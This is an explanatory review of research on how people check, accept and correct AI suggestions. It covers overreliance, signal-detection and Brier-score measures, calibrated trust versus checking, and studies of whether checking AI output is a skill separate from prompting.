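# Auditing AI output: how people check, accept and correct what a model suggests

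## Accepting, checking and correcting: definitions and measures

Auditing AI output means examining what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced to find out whether it is right and what to change if it is not. For example, a lawyer looks up the cases a chatbot has cited, and a programmer reads generated code before running it. Auditing is necessary because AI systems are often right but sometimes wrong, and their wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that a language model had invented.

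Several fields study how people check, accept and correct what a machine suggests. Psychologists studying cockpit automation measured this before language models existed. Researchers in human-computer interaction run experiments on how people take advice from AI, and specialists in testing have recently begun to score checking as a skill. Each group has its own vocabulary, and the same word can have opposite meanings in different papers, so this section first defines a few terms.

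A suggestion is any AI output that a person may accept, reject or change, such as an answer, a figure, a diagnosis, a piece of code or a plan. Auditing and checking both mean examining a suggestion. Accepting a suggestion means using it unchanged, whether or not anyone examined it first.

### What a person can do with a suggestion

A person can accept a suggestion unread, check it and then accept it, flag it as wrong, or correct it. In the first two cases the document goes out unchanged, so nobody who sees only the document can tell whether the person checked the suggestion.

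Overreliance means accepting suggestions that are wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats reliance as an observable action and trust as an attitude, and Ibrahim and colleagues do the same. By this definition, someone who checks a wrong figure for ten minutes and then accepts it has overrelied as much as someone who never looked. This makes overreliance easy to count, but researchers can't tell from the count alone whether people failed to check or checked badly. One possible cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right.

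People can also flag an error without correcting it. In an experiment with two possible answers, rejecting one leaves only the other, so flagging an error also corrects it. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows that a block of code is faulty still has to fix it.

### The steps of an audit

Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Co-audit*, describe work with a generative model as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. They define the audit as the user's evaluation of the response, "in the sense of a systematic review". They focus mainly on software that helps users audit (co-audit tools), but their definition also covers unaided checking.

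An audit, as Gordon and colleagues define it, can end with the user satisfied, with the discovery of a mistake, or with the user realising that the intent itself was mistaken and the request has to change. A mistake is any part of the response that does not match what the user intended, so an accurate summary of the wrong chapter counts as one. They concede that in creative work, whether there is a mistake at all may be a matter of taste. Experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by giving participants a question with a known answer, but participants then cannot discover that they have asked the wrong question.

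An audit has four steps: deciding to check, finding the fault, judging it to be a fault, and repairing it. Each can fail while the others succeed. Suppose an assistant writes in a draft report that sales grew by 12%, but the figure in the source table is 8%. One reader never opens the table. A second opens it but reads the wrong row. A third sees the 8% but concludes that the table must cover a different period. A fourth recognises the error and asks the assistant for a new draft, which has the right growth figure but a new mistake two lines down. All four send out a faulty report, and each would need a different kind of help.

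*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats noticing the relevant cues as a separate precondition. A poor interface, too little time, lapses of attention, low motivation or gaps in training can prevent it. Gordon and colleagues treat repair as a separate problem, since a user who has found a mistake must still choose whether to rewrite the prompt, work on the faulty output, or abandon the tool for that task. An experiment that scores only the final answer combines noticing and repair in a single number.

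### Errors of commission and omission

Research on aviation also distinguishes between a machine giving a wrong cue and failing to give one. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report on research for NASA, defines commission errors as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite other information that contradicts it. It defines omission errors as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

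Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. On simulated flights, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that it was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had to watch the instruments throughout. On another six events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these directives 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because it gained more on the events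 the aid handled properly than it lost on the others.

Omission errors are harder to describe in terms of suggestions than commission errors, in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion. In an omission error, the machine suggests nothing and the person assumes that all is well. The same can happen with text. A summary of a patient's notes that leaves out an allergy may contain no false sentence, so a reader who checks each sentence against the notes will accept it. To catch the error, the reader has to go through the notes and check that the summary includes what it should. Researchers who compute a catch rate only over the sentences in the summary leave such errors out.

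### Catch rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

Researchers can score a checker only if they know which suggestions are wrong. Many therefore use planted errors, mistakes they deliberately put into a suggestion. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, let a model write a draft and then use a program to insert errors into it (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

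With "flagged as wrong" as the positive response, the catch rate, H, is the share of wrong suggestions that a person flags, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of right suggestions that the person flags. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, combines these rates into two measures, one of how well the person tells wrong suggestions from right ones and one of how readily the person flags suggestions.

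The underlying picture is simple. Every suggestion leaves the checker with some amount of doubt. Wrong suggestions cause more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, and now and then a right suggestion looks more dubious than a wrong one. Imagine two bell curves of equal width along a scale of doubt, one for right suggestions and one further up for wrong ones. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d', the measure of discrimination. The checker flags everything above some point on the scale. This point is the threshold, and c is its distance from the midpoint between the peaks. In formulas:

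d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of cases lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of all cases lie below the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lie below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from the picture. If the peak for right suggestions is at −d'/2 and the peak for wrong ones is at +d'/2, the share of wrong suggestions above the threshold c gives z(H) = d'/2 − c, and the share of right suggestions above it gives z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives −2c.

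A d' of 0 means the person flags right and wrong suggestions at the same rate. A positive c means the person needs a lot of doubt before flagging a suggestion, and a negative c means they need only a little.

### Three readers of the same hundred suggestions

Three readers receive the same 100 suggestions, 20 of which are wrong. Reader A accepts all of them. Reader B flags 12 of the wrong suggestions and 8 of the right ones. Reader C flags 16 of the wrong ones and 32 of the right ones.

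| Reader | H | FA | Right verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 | undefined | undefined |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 84 | 1.535 | 0.514 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 64 | 1.095 | −0.294 |

For B, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.1) is −1.282, a difference of 1.535. For C, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.4) is −0.253, a difference of 1.095. C catches the most errors but is worse than B at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

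Overall accuracy hides most of the difference between A and B. A reaches 80 right verdicts without reading anything, while B catches 12 errors and is only four points ahead. Right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by four to one here, so accuracy mostly counts the right suggestions that the reader left alone. The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. If only 2 in 100 suggestions were wrong, A would score 98 and B, at the same rates as before, would score about 89.

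A catch rate also proves little without a false alarm rate. Someone who flags all 100 suggestions has a perfect catch rate. Someone who flags four in five at random will, on average, catch 16 errors and raise 64 false alarms. C also catches 16 errors, with only 32 false alarms, but C catches more errors than B because C's threshold is lower. If B lowered the threshold enough to catch 16 errors, the model predicts a false alarm rate of about 0.24, or about 20 correct suggestions flagged, compared with C's 32. Peh and colleagues note that a test that scores only catches rewards suspicion, so they include true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

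C misses 4 fewer errors than B but raises 24 more false alarms, so C's threshold is the better of the two when a missed error does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm.

The formulas fail for reader A, who has no d' because the z of 0 is minus infinity. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds one half to each count and one to the total before dividing. It would give A a d' of about 0.52, even though A has not told any wrong suggestion from a right one, only because the counts of 20 and 80 are unequal. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating d' across several tasks. A d' from one short task with few errors deserves little weight.

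A d' calculated over all suggestions mixes the decision to check with the quality of the checking. A person might check a random half of the suggestions and accept the rest unread. If H is 0.9 and FA is 0.05 on the checked half, d' for that half is about 2.93. Over all suggestions, the rates are 0.45 and 0.025, and d' falls to about 1.83, although the person's ability to spot errors is the same. To separate how often people check from how well they check, researchers need a record of which suggestions people examined.

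Real data can mislead in the same way as the three readers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with a written explanation for every verdict. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) because it overrode less of the right advice, 22.6% against 32.2%. It was worse at catching the model's errors, overriding only 35.4% of the wrong advice, against 43.8% in the first group.

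These group rates give a d' of about 0.31 for the plain display and 0.38 for the fuller one, while c rises from 0.31 to 0.56. Discrimination hardly changed, and people became readier to accept the advice. The evidence that they got worse at catching wrong advice is mixed, and there is no sign that they got better. The differences in overriding wrong advice across all four groups were not significant (p = 0.218), but the effect of showing the separate verdicts, pooled over groups, was significant (p = 0.040). Both groups would have scored 75% by doing what reader A does.

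Some papers label the outcomes the other way round. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Reader B would then have a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.4. The d' is still 1.535, but c changes from 0.514 to −0.514. A negative c in their paper therefore means that a person tends to accept advice, whereas it means that they tend to flag it when flagging is the positive response.

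Their rates also cover fewer cases, only those where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, because they assume that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. Over ten datasets, people in these cases adopted the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d' of roughly 0.43, well below either B or C.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

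Much of the experimental literature uses the concept of appropriate reliance instead of d', which means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found more than half a dozen measures. Accuracy was the most common, used in 16 experiments. Several of the others record only how much the AI influenced people.

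| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final decisions that are right | Whether the person caught errors or simply accepted good advice |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's | Whether the AI was right |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer, among cases of initial disagreement | Whether the change was for the better |
| Weight of advice | How far a person moves from a first estimate towards the AI's | Whether the AI's estimate was any good |
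| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final decisions, among cases of initial disagreement | Errors that the person and the AI share |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide all decisions into four shares: correct adherence (accepting right advice), wrong adherence (accepting wrong advice), correct overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and wrong overriding (rejecting right advice). Final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overriding, while the AI's accuracy is correct adherence plus wrong overriding. A person therefore improves on the AI only when correct overriding exceeds wrong overriding. This is true of reader B (12 against 8) but not of reader C (16 against 32).

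They illustrate the point with an AI that is right on 7 of 10 decisions. Accepting everything gives 70% accuracy, and rejecting everything gives 30%. If a person accepts seven of the ten recommendations, accuracy can range from 40%, if those include all three wrong ones, to 100%, if they are the seven right ones. The four shares are enough to compute H and FA, but they don't show what the person would have answered alone.

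A person who follows correct advice may have recognised it as correct or may already have held the same view, and the final answer is the same either way. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the full definitions of the two ratios that summarise the result. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person changed to the right answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person ended with the right answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. The two ratios are needed together, because a person who never changes an answer has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and a person who always follows the advice has the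 reverse.

Neither ratio includes cases in which the person's first answer agrees with the advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because, when all answers coincide, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This is reasonable for studying reliance, but it leaves out a large part of checking. Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 70 right. The AI gets 80 right, including 60 that the person also got right. This leaves 20 cases in which only the AI was right, 10 in which only the person was right, and 10 in which both made the same error. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 and keeps their own in 8 of the 10 where only they were right, RAIR is 0.6 and RSR is 0.8. But if the person also accepts the 10 shared errors, the catch rate over all 20 wrong suggestions is only 0.4, and final accuracy is 80%,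 the same as for the AI alone.

Shared errors, where the person and the model are both wrong at first, are probably the hardest to catch, because the checker's first thought agrees with the model's. Relative self-reliance (RSR) gives no credit for catching such an error and reaching the right answer. Raees and Papangelis list the same event as appropriate reliance under the older convention, which considers only the advice and the final decision.

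Schoeffer and colleagues object to the two-step procedure because many real decisions involve no independent first answer, and giving one may anchor the person to it. In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments used a procedure of this kind, so their results describe people who had already worked through the problem. People who ask a chatbot a question usually haven't done this, which leaves them less prepared to check its answer.

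Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. They distinguish the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. This distinction resembles the one between c and d', but they express both problems as losses in the value of decisions. Neither this measure nor any of the others identifies the step of the audit at which a person went wrong.

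All of these measures also work best when a suggestion is simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that output from language models can be partly right. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had developed the existing measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed answer. A person who changes one figure in a two-page plan has neither accepted nor rejected the plan. Peh and colleagues deal with this by scoring individual statements. H is the share of unsupported statements that a person corrects, and FA is the share of true statements that the person changes. These rates give a d' for a whole document, but someone must first decide where each statement begins and ends.

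## How checking differs from calibrated trust

A person can trust an AI system exactly as much as it deserves and still accept every one of its errors, so checking is not the same as calibrated trust. The two are easy to confuse because both are meant to protect people from an unreliable system.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers, gives the standard account of calibrated trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. When people trust automation more than its abilities justify, they misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system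 malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When people trust automation too little, they reject help it could have given them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

Lee and See say that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If a chatbot is right on 90% of questions of a certain kind, a user with calibrated trust expects about nine in ten of its answers to those questions to be right.

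### Why calibration leaves the catch rate open

Calibrated trust matches how often a system is right over a class of cases, such as tax questions or short Python functions. It doesn't identify which answers in that class are wrong, so two people with the same trust can catch different numbers of errors. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 100 answers, and two people who both expect nine in ten to be right each reject ten answers. One may reject all ten errors, while the other rejects ten correct answers and catches no errors.

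The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, makes the difference visible. A person states the probability that each answer is right. The score is the mean squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. If we group the answers by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

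Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = sum of w(p − r)² over the groups

resolution = sum of w(r − R)² over the groups

uncertainty = R(1 − R)

Here p is the probability the person states for a group, r is the share of the group's answers that are right, w is the group's share of all answers, and R is the share of all answers that are right. Calibration error is zero when the stated probability matches the share of right answers in every group. Resolution is zero when every group has the same share of right answers, and grows as the person separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the AI.

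Three hypothetical readers judge answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, so uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Reader D gives every answer a probability of 0.9. Reader E gives 0.975 to 80% of the answers, which are right 97.5% of the time, and 0.6 to the other 20%, which are right 60% of the time. Reader F gives 0.6 to every right answer and 0.4 to every wrong one.

| Reader | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
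|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| E | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| F | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

D and E are both perfectly calibrated, but only E can pick out answers worth doubting. Of 100 answers, 10 are wrong. E's doubtful group contains 20 answers, and flagging them catches 8 of the 10 errors and raises 12 false alarms among the 90 right answers, a d' of about 1.95. D has no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If D flags 20 at random, that catches 2 errors and raises 18 false alarms on average, a d' of 0.

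F has the worst calibration and the worst Brier score, but catches every error with no false alarms by flagging every answer with trust below 0.5. F trusts right answers far too little and wrong ones too much, but always trusts wrong answers less than right ones. So catching errors does not require good calibration, and D shows that good calibration is not enough to catch them.

### Trust set case by case

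This argument treats trust as one number for a whole class of answers, but trust can be finer than that. Besides calibration, Lee and See want trust to have resolution, meaning that differences in a system's capability produce matching differences in trust. They also want it to be specific to particular functions of the system and to changes in its capability from moment to moment. If we kept dividing the classes until each contained a single answer, calibrated trust would mean full confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one, which is perfect discrimination. On this view, checking and calibrated trust differ only in degree.

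Raees and Papangelis separate checking from trust by definition, using the word "trust" only for a broad impression of a system. This makes the terms clearer but does not answer the objection, which is correct in the ideal case, where perfectly specific trust and perfect discrimination would sort the answers identically.

Checking and calibrated trust require different evidence. A person can calibrate trust in a class of answers by counting how many of the system's past answers were right. A new answer has no record of its own, so the person has to check it by opening the source, redoing the sum or running the code. Trust in that one answer is then a result of checking and cannot replace it. Reader E's 60% trust in the 20 doubtful answers is already accurate, so E knows that about 8 are wrong, but better calibration would not reveal which ones.

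People can get some evidence about a single answer without checking it, for example from how confident the AI appears. If the AI is more confident when it is right, a property called metacognitive sensitivity, a user can judge its answers by confidence alone. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that measuring this property would help people decide when to take an AI's advice. They also note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even when its information is inaccurate. A user who judges answers this way will accept the errors the AI states most confidently.

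A check can also supply the right answer, which distrusting a wrong one can't do. But trust still helps a checker decide which answers to check. Suppose D and E each have time to look up 20 answers, and a lookup always shows whether an answer is right. E should look up the 20 doubtful ones. E then finds 8 errors and clears the 12 good answers that would otherwise have been false alarms. D, choosing at random, finds 2 errors on average.

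The experimental evidence on directing attention is limited but supports the same conclusion. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle plausible but false output, distinguishing skepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). General warnings that an AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. Describing where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three domains. However, Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared riskier and safer kinds of content within a single study design, so nobody has yet shown directly that people scrutinise an answer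 more because they recognise its subject as error-prone.

A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people inattentive either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can do.

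### Learning an adviser's record without judging its answers

If calibrated trust and checking are different, people should sometimes show one without the other. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they could look for both.

In Experiment 1, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer. Depending on the student's group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's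 first answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. In every group, the adviser was right in this last conversation for about half of the students.

The fifth conversation distinguishes between the two abilities. Students who had adjusted to the adviser's record should switch to its answer more often if the record was good, while students who could judge the answer itself should switch more often if the answer was true.

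The students adjusted to the adviser's record. They adopted its answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. But there is no sign that they could tell true answers from false ones. They adopted true answers 76% of the time and false ones 82%, a difference that was not significant (d' of about −0.2). Students whose adviser had always been right accepted 96% of its false answers. Overall, accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

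Even the adjustment was incomplete. Students rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and still followed it more often than not.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback, and the effect of the record disappeared. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

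| Last conversation | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The table gives the share of students who adopted the adviser's answer. The difference in the bottom row is not significant. In both experiments without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

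Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. When given feedback, they followed the hint 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% of the time if those hints had been wrong. This effect of the track record was not significantly smaller than in conversation. A one-line hint contains no reasoning to examine, so people can evidently adjust to a track record without examining anything.

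Participants did have some ability to tell true answers from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right. People adopted its true answers 81% of the time and its false ones 71%, a small but significant difference (d' of about 0.3). The estimated gap grew with people's confidence in their first answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. This was mostly because people whose first answer was right were less likely to adopt a false one when they were more confident. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

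In Experiment 4, which recruited adults online and gave everyone feedback, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People adopted 78% of the model's true answers and 63% of its false ones, a gap that fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). With human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. The two gaps did not differ significantly.

Some evidence also suggests the opposite pattern, in which people resist false answers without losing trust in their source. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser adopted its true answers 81% of the time and its false ones 48%. Yet by the last conversation, they were no more wary of the adviser that had always been wrong. This evidence is weaker because the analysis was exploratory and because, in those early conversations, an adviser that argued for a false answer also had a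 bad record. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, the gap appeared in Experiment 2 (88% against 54%) but not in Experiment 3 (65% against 59%).

Students in these experiments were told not to use outside sources, and they earned nothing extra for right answers. In Experiment 1, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. Because the students could only think and question the adviser, their low ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is weak evidence about people who can look an answer up. The advisers were also trying to persuade, so their false answers may have been better defended than ordinary mistakes.

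### Making people more cautious

An intervention can correct excessive trust without helping people find errors. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on 397 people recruited online. Participants answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time.

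A control group saw the advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group received advice that left the answer implicit, either by arguing for an option without naming it or by leaving out the last step of a calculation.

The table shows how often people followed the LSAT advice when their first answer differed from it. The last columns give d' and c, calculated from the two rates by counting each refusal to follow the advice as a flag.

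| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting and implicit answers both significantly reduced overreliance. Highlighting hardly changed people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d'). It mainly lowered their threshold for rejecting advice, so they rejected more of both kinds, although the drop in following right advice was not significant. Implicit answers also lowered the threshold, and raised d' somewhat more than highlighting did.

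Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is the only result that suggests better discrimination between right and wrong advice, and it deserves caution. The experiment included twelve such comparisons, counting three ways of scoring the jar estimates, and twelve comparisons at the usual 0.05 significance level produce 0.6 false positives on average when nothing has an effect. The disclaimer also did not improve the ratio on the jars. Finally, the ratio rises when people become more cautious, even if they discriminate no better. If the control group kept its d' of 0.26 but became cautious enough to follow only 38% of wrong advice, its ratio would rise to about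 1.27.

The jar task is the clearest case of people becoming more cautious without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, and as followed if the person moved noticeably towards it. With implicit answers, people followed bad advice 57% of the time, down from 85% in the control group, but they also followed good advice less often, 67% of the time instead of 91%. Their ability to tell the two apart (d') was 0.26, compared with 0.30 in the control group, even though they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

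On the LSAT questions, accuracy across all four groups rose from 36.0% to 46.1% with advice. Always following the advice would have given 50%, and always choosing correctly between the advice and their own answer would have given participants 62.1%. Participants also judged their own choices poorly, gaining more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after choosing well.

Other interventions have a similarly uneven record. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it reduced it and six with no clear effect. Part of the difficulty is that researchers seldom observe the checking itself. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all studies measure reliance, while few directly measure whether people became skeptical or verified anything. Bo and colleagues asked participants not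 to consult outside sources, so those reminded to verify the advice could do little more than reconsider it.

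## Whether checking is a separate skill from using AI well

A person can write clear prompts, choose suitable tasks for an AI and produce good work with it without being good at finding its mistakes. How often this happens is an empirical question. If good users of AI were nearly always good checkers, employers and teachers could test and train a single skill, and they would learn little from a separate test of checking.

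### What would count as evidence

If checking is a distinct skill, people who do well on one checking task, such as finding errors in a contract, should also do well on others, such as finding errors in a spreadsheet. Otherwise, checking contracts and checking spreadsheets would be separate skills. Scores on checking tasks should also correlate more closely with one another than with scores for prompting, subject knowledge or general ability. If they correlated just as closely with scores on a subject test, the checking tasks would be measuring subject knowledge rather than a separate skill. Finally, the scores should predict how many errors people catch at work.

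Researchers can't simply compare raw correlations, because chance lowers them. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. It limits how strongly two tests can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Short, unreliable checking tasks can make checking and prompting look like one skill even if they are different. Suppose two checking tasks measure exactly the same skill, each with a reliability of 0.4. They will correlate at only 0.4. Suppose also that the true correlation between checking and prompting is 0.7, and that the prompting test has a reliability of 0.8. Each checking task will then correlate with the prompting score at 0.7 × √(0.4 × 0.8), which is also about 0.4. If the researchers make each checking task three times as long, its reliability rises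 to about 0.67. The two checking tasks then correlate with each other at about 0.67, and each correlates with prompting at about 0.51.

Low reliability is a realistic worry. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research on practical examinations, in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get.

### Agreement between checking tasks

Researchers have found consistent differences between people within a single task, but not yet across tasks. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that participants overrelied on the AI at different rates, even though they were equally expert at the task, and that each person's rate stayed stable throughout the experiment. These rates correlated only marginally with the Big Five personality traits and with need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought. Everyone did the same game-like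 task, so the study doesn't show whether the same people would overrely on an AI when reading a contract.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found similar differences when they reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. The participants judged the sentiment of texts or answered logical reasoning questions, some alone and some with fixed AI advice and explanations. For those with advice, Riedl and Weidmann separated overall judgement (how often a person was right) from deference (how much the person's accuracy depended on whether the advice was right). People varied nearly as much in deference as in judgement, with standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.73 for deference and 0.73 to 0.90 for judgement on the statistical model's scale. This resembles the distinction between threshold and discrimination, and it suggests that a person's readiness to accept advice is fairly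 steady within a task. But Riedl and Weidmann did not test whether someone who deferred on one task also deferred on another.

### Prompting and checking

Prompting skill can be measured on its own. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants wrote an instruction for an AI assistant in a fictional scenario, and a panel of language models scored it. The panel's average scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings. The researchers used the prompting scores only to select participants, so they had no checking scores to compare with them.

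Evidence from real conversations is mixed on whether checking is a separate skill. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code. Users in those conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). We would expect this pattern if prompting and checking were separate skills.

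Users who refined their work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to point out missing context. This suggests that active users both refine their work and check Claude's output.

Neither finding settles whether checking is a separate skill, because both are based on individual conversations rather than individual people. The same user may give many instructions and check little when making a party invitation, then do the reverse with a tax question. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any behaviour. Anthropic notes that users may check a program by running it elsewhere, which leaves no trace in the chat.

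### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann's main analysis compares people, using data from 667 participants and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. According to the analysis, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, and Llama raised it by 16.

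The analysis uses item response theory, a family of models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. It gives each person one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ:

P(right alone) = L(θ − β)

P(right with AI) = L(κ − β − γ)

Here β is the difficulty of the question for someone working alone, and γ is the change in its difficulty when an AI is available. The function L(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right, and a person one unit above it has a 73% chance.

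A model with two abilities per person, one for solving the questions and one for using AI, predicted the answers much better than a model with one, by about five standard errors. If using AI required no ability beyond solving the questions, the two models would have predicted the answers about equally well. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.54), so they share about 12% of their variation.

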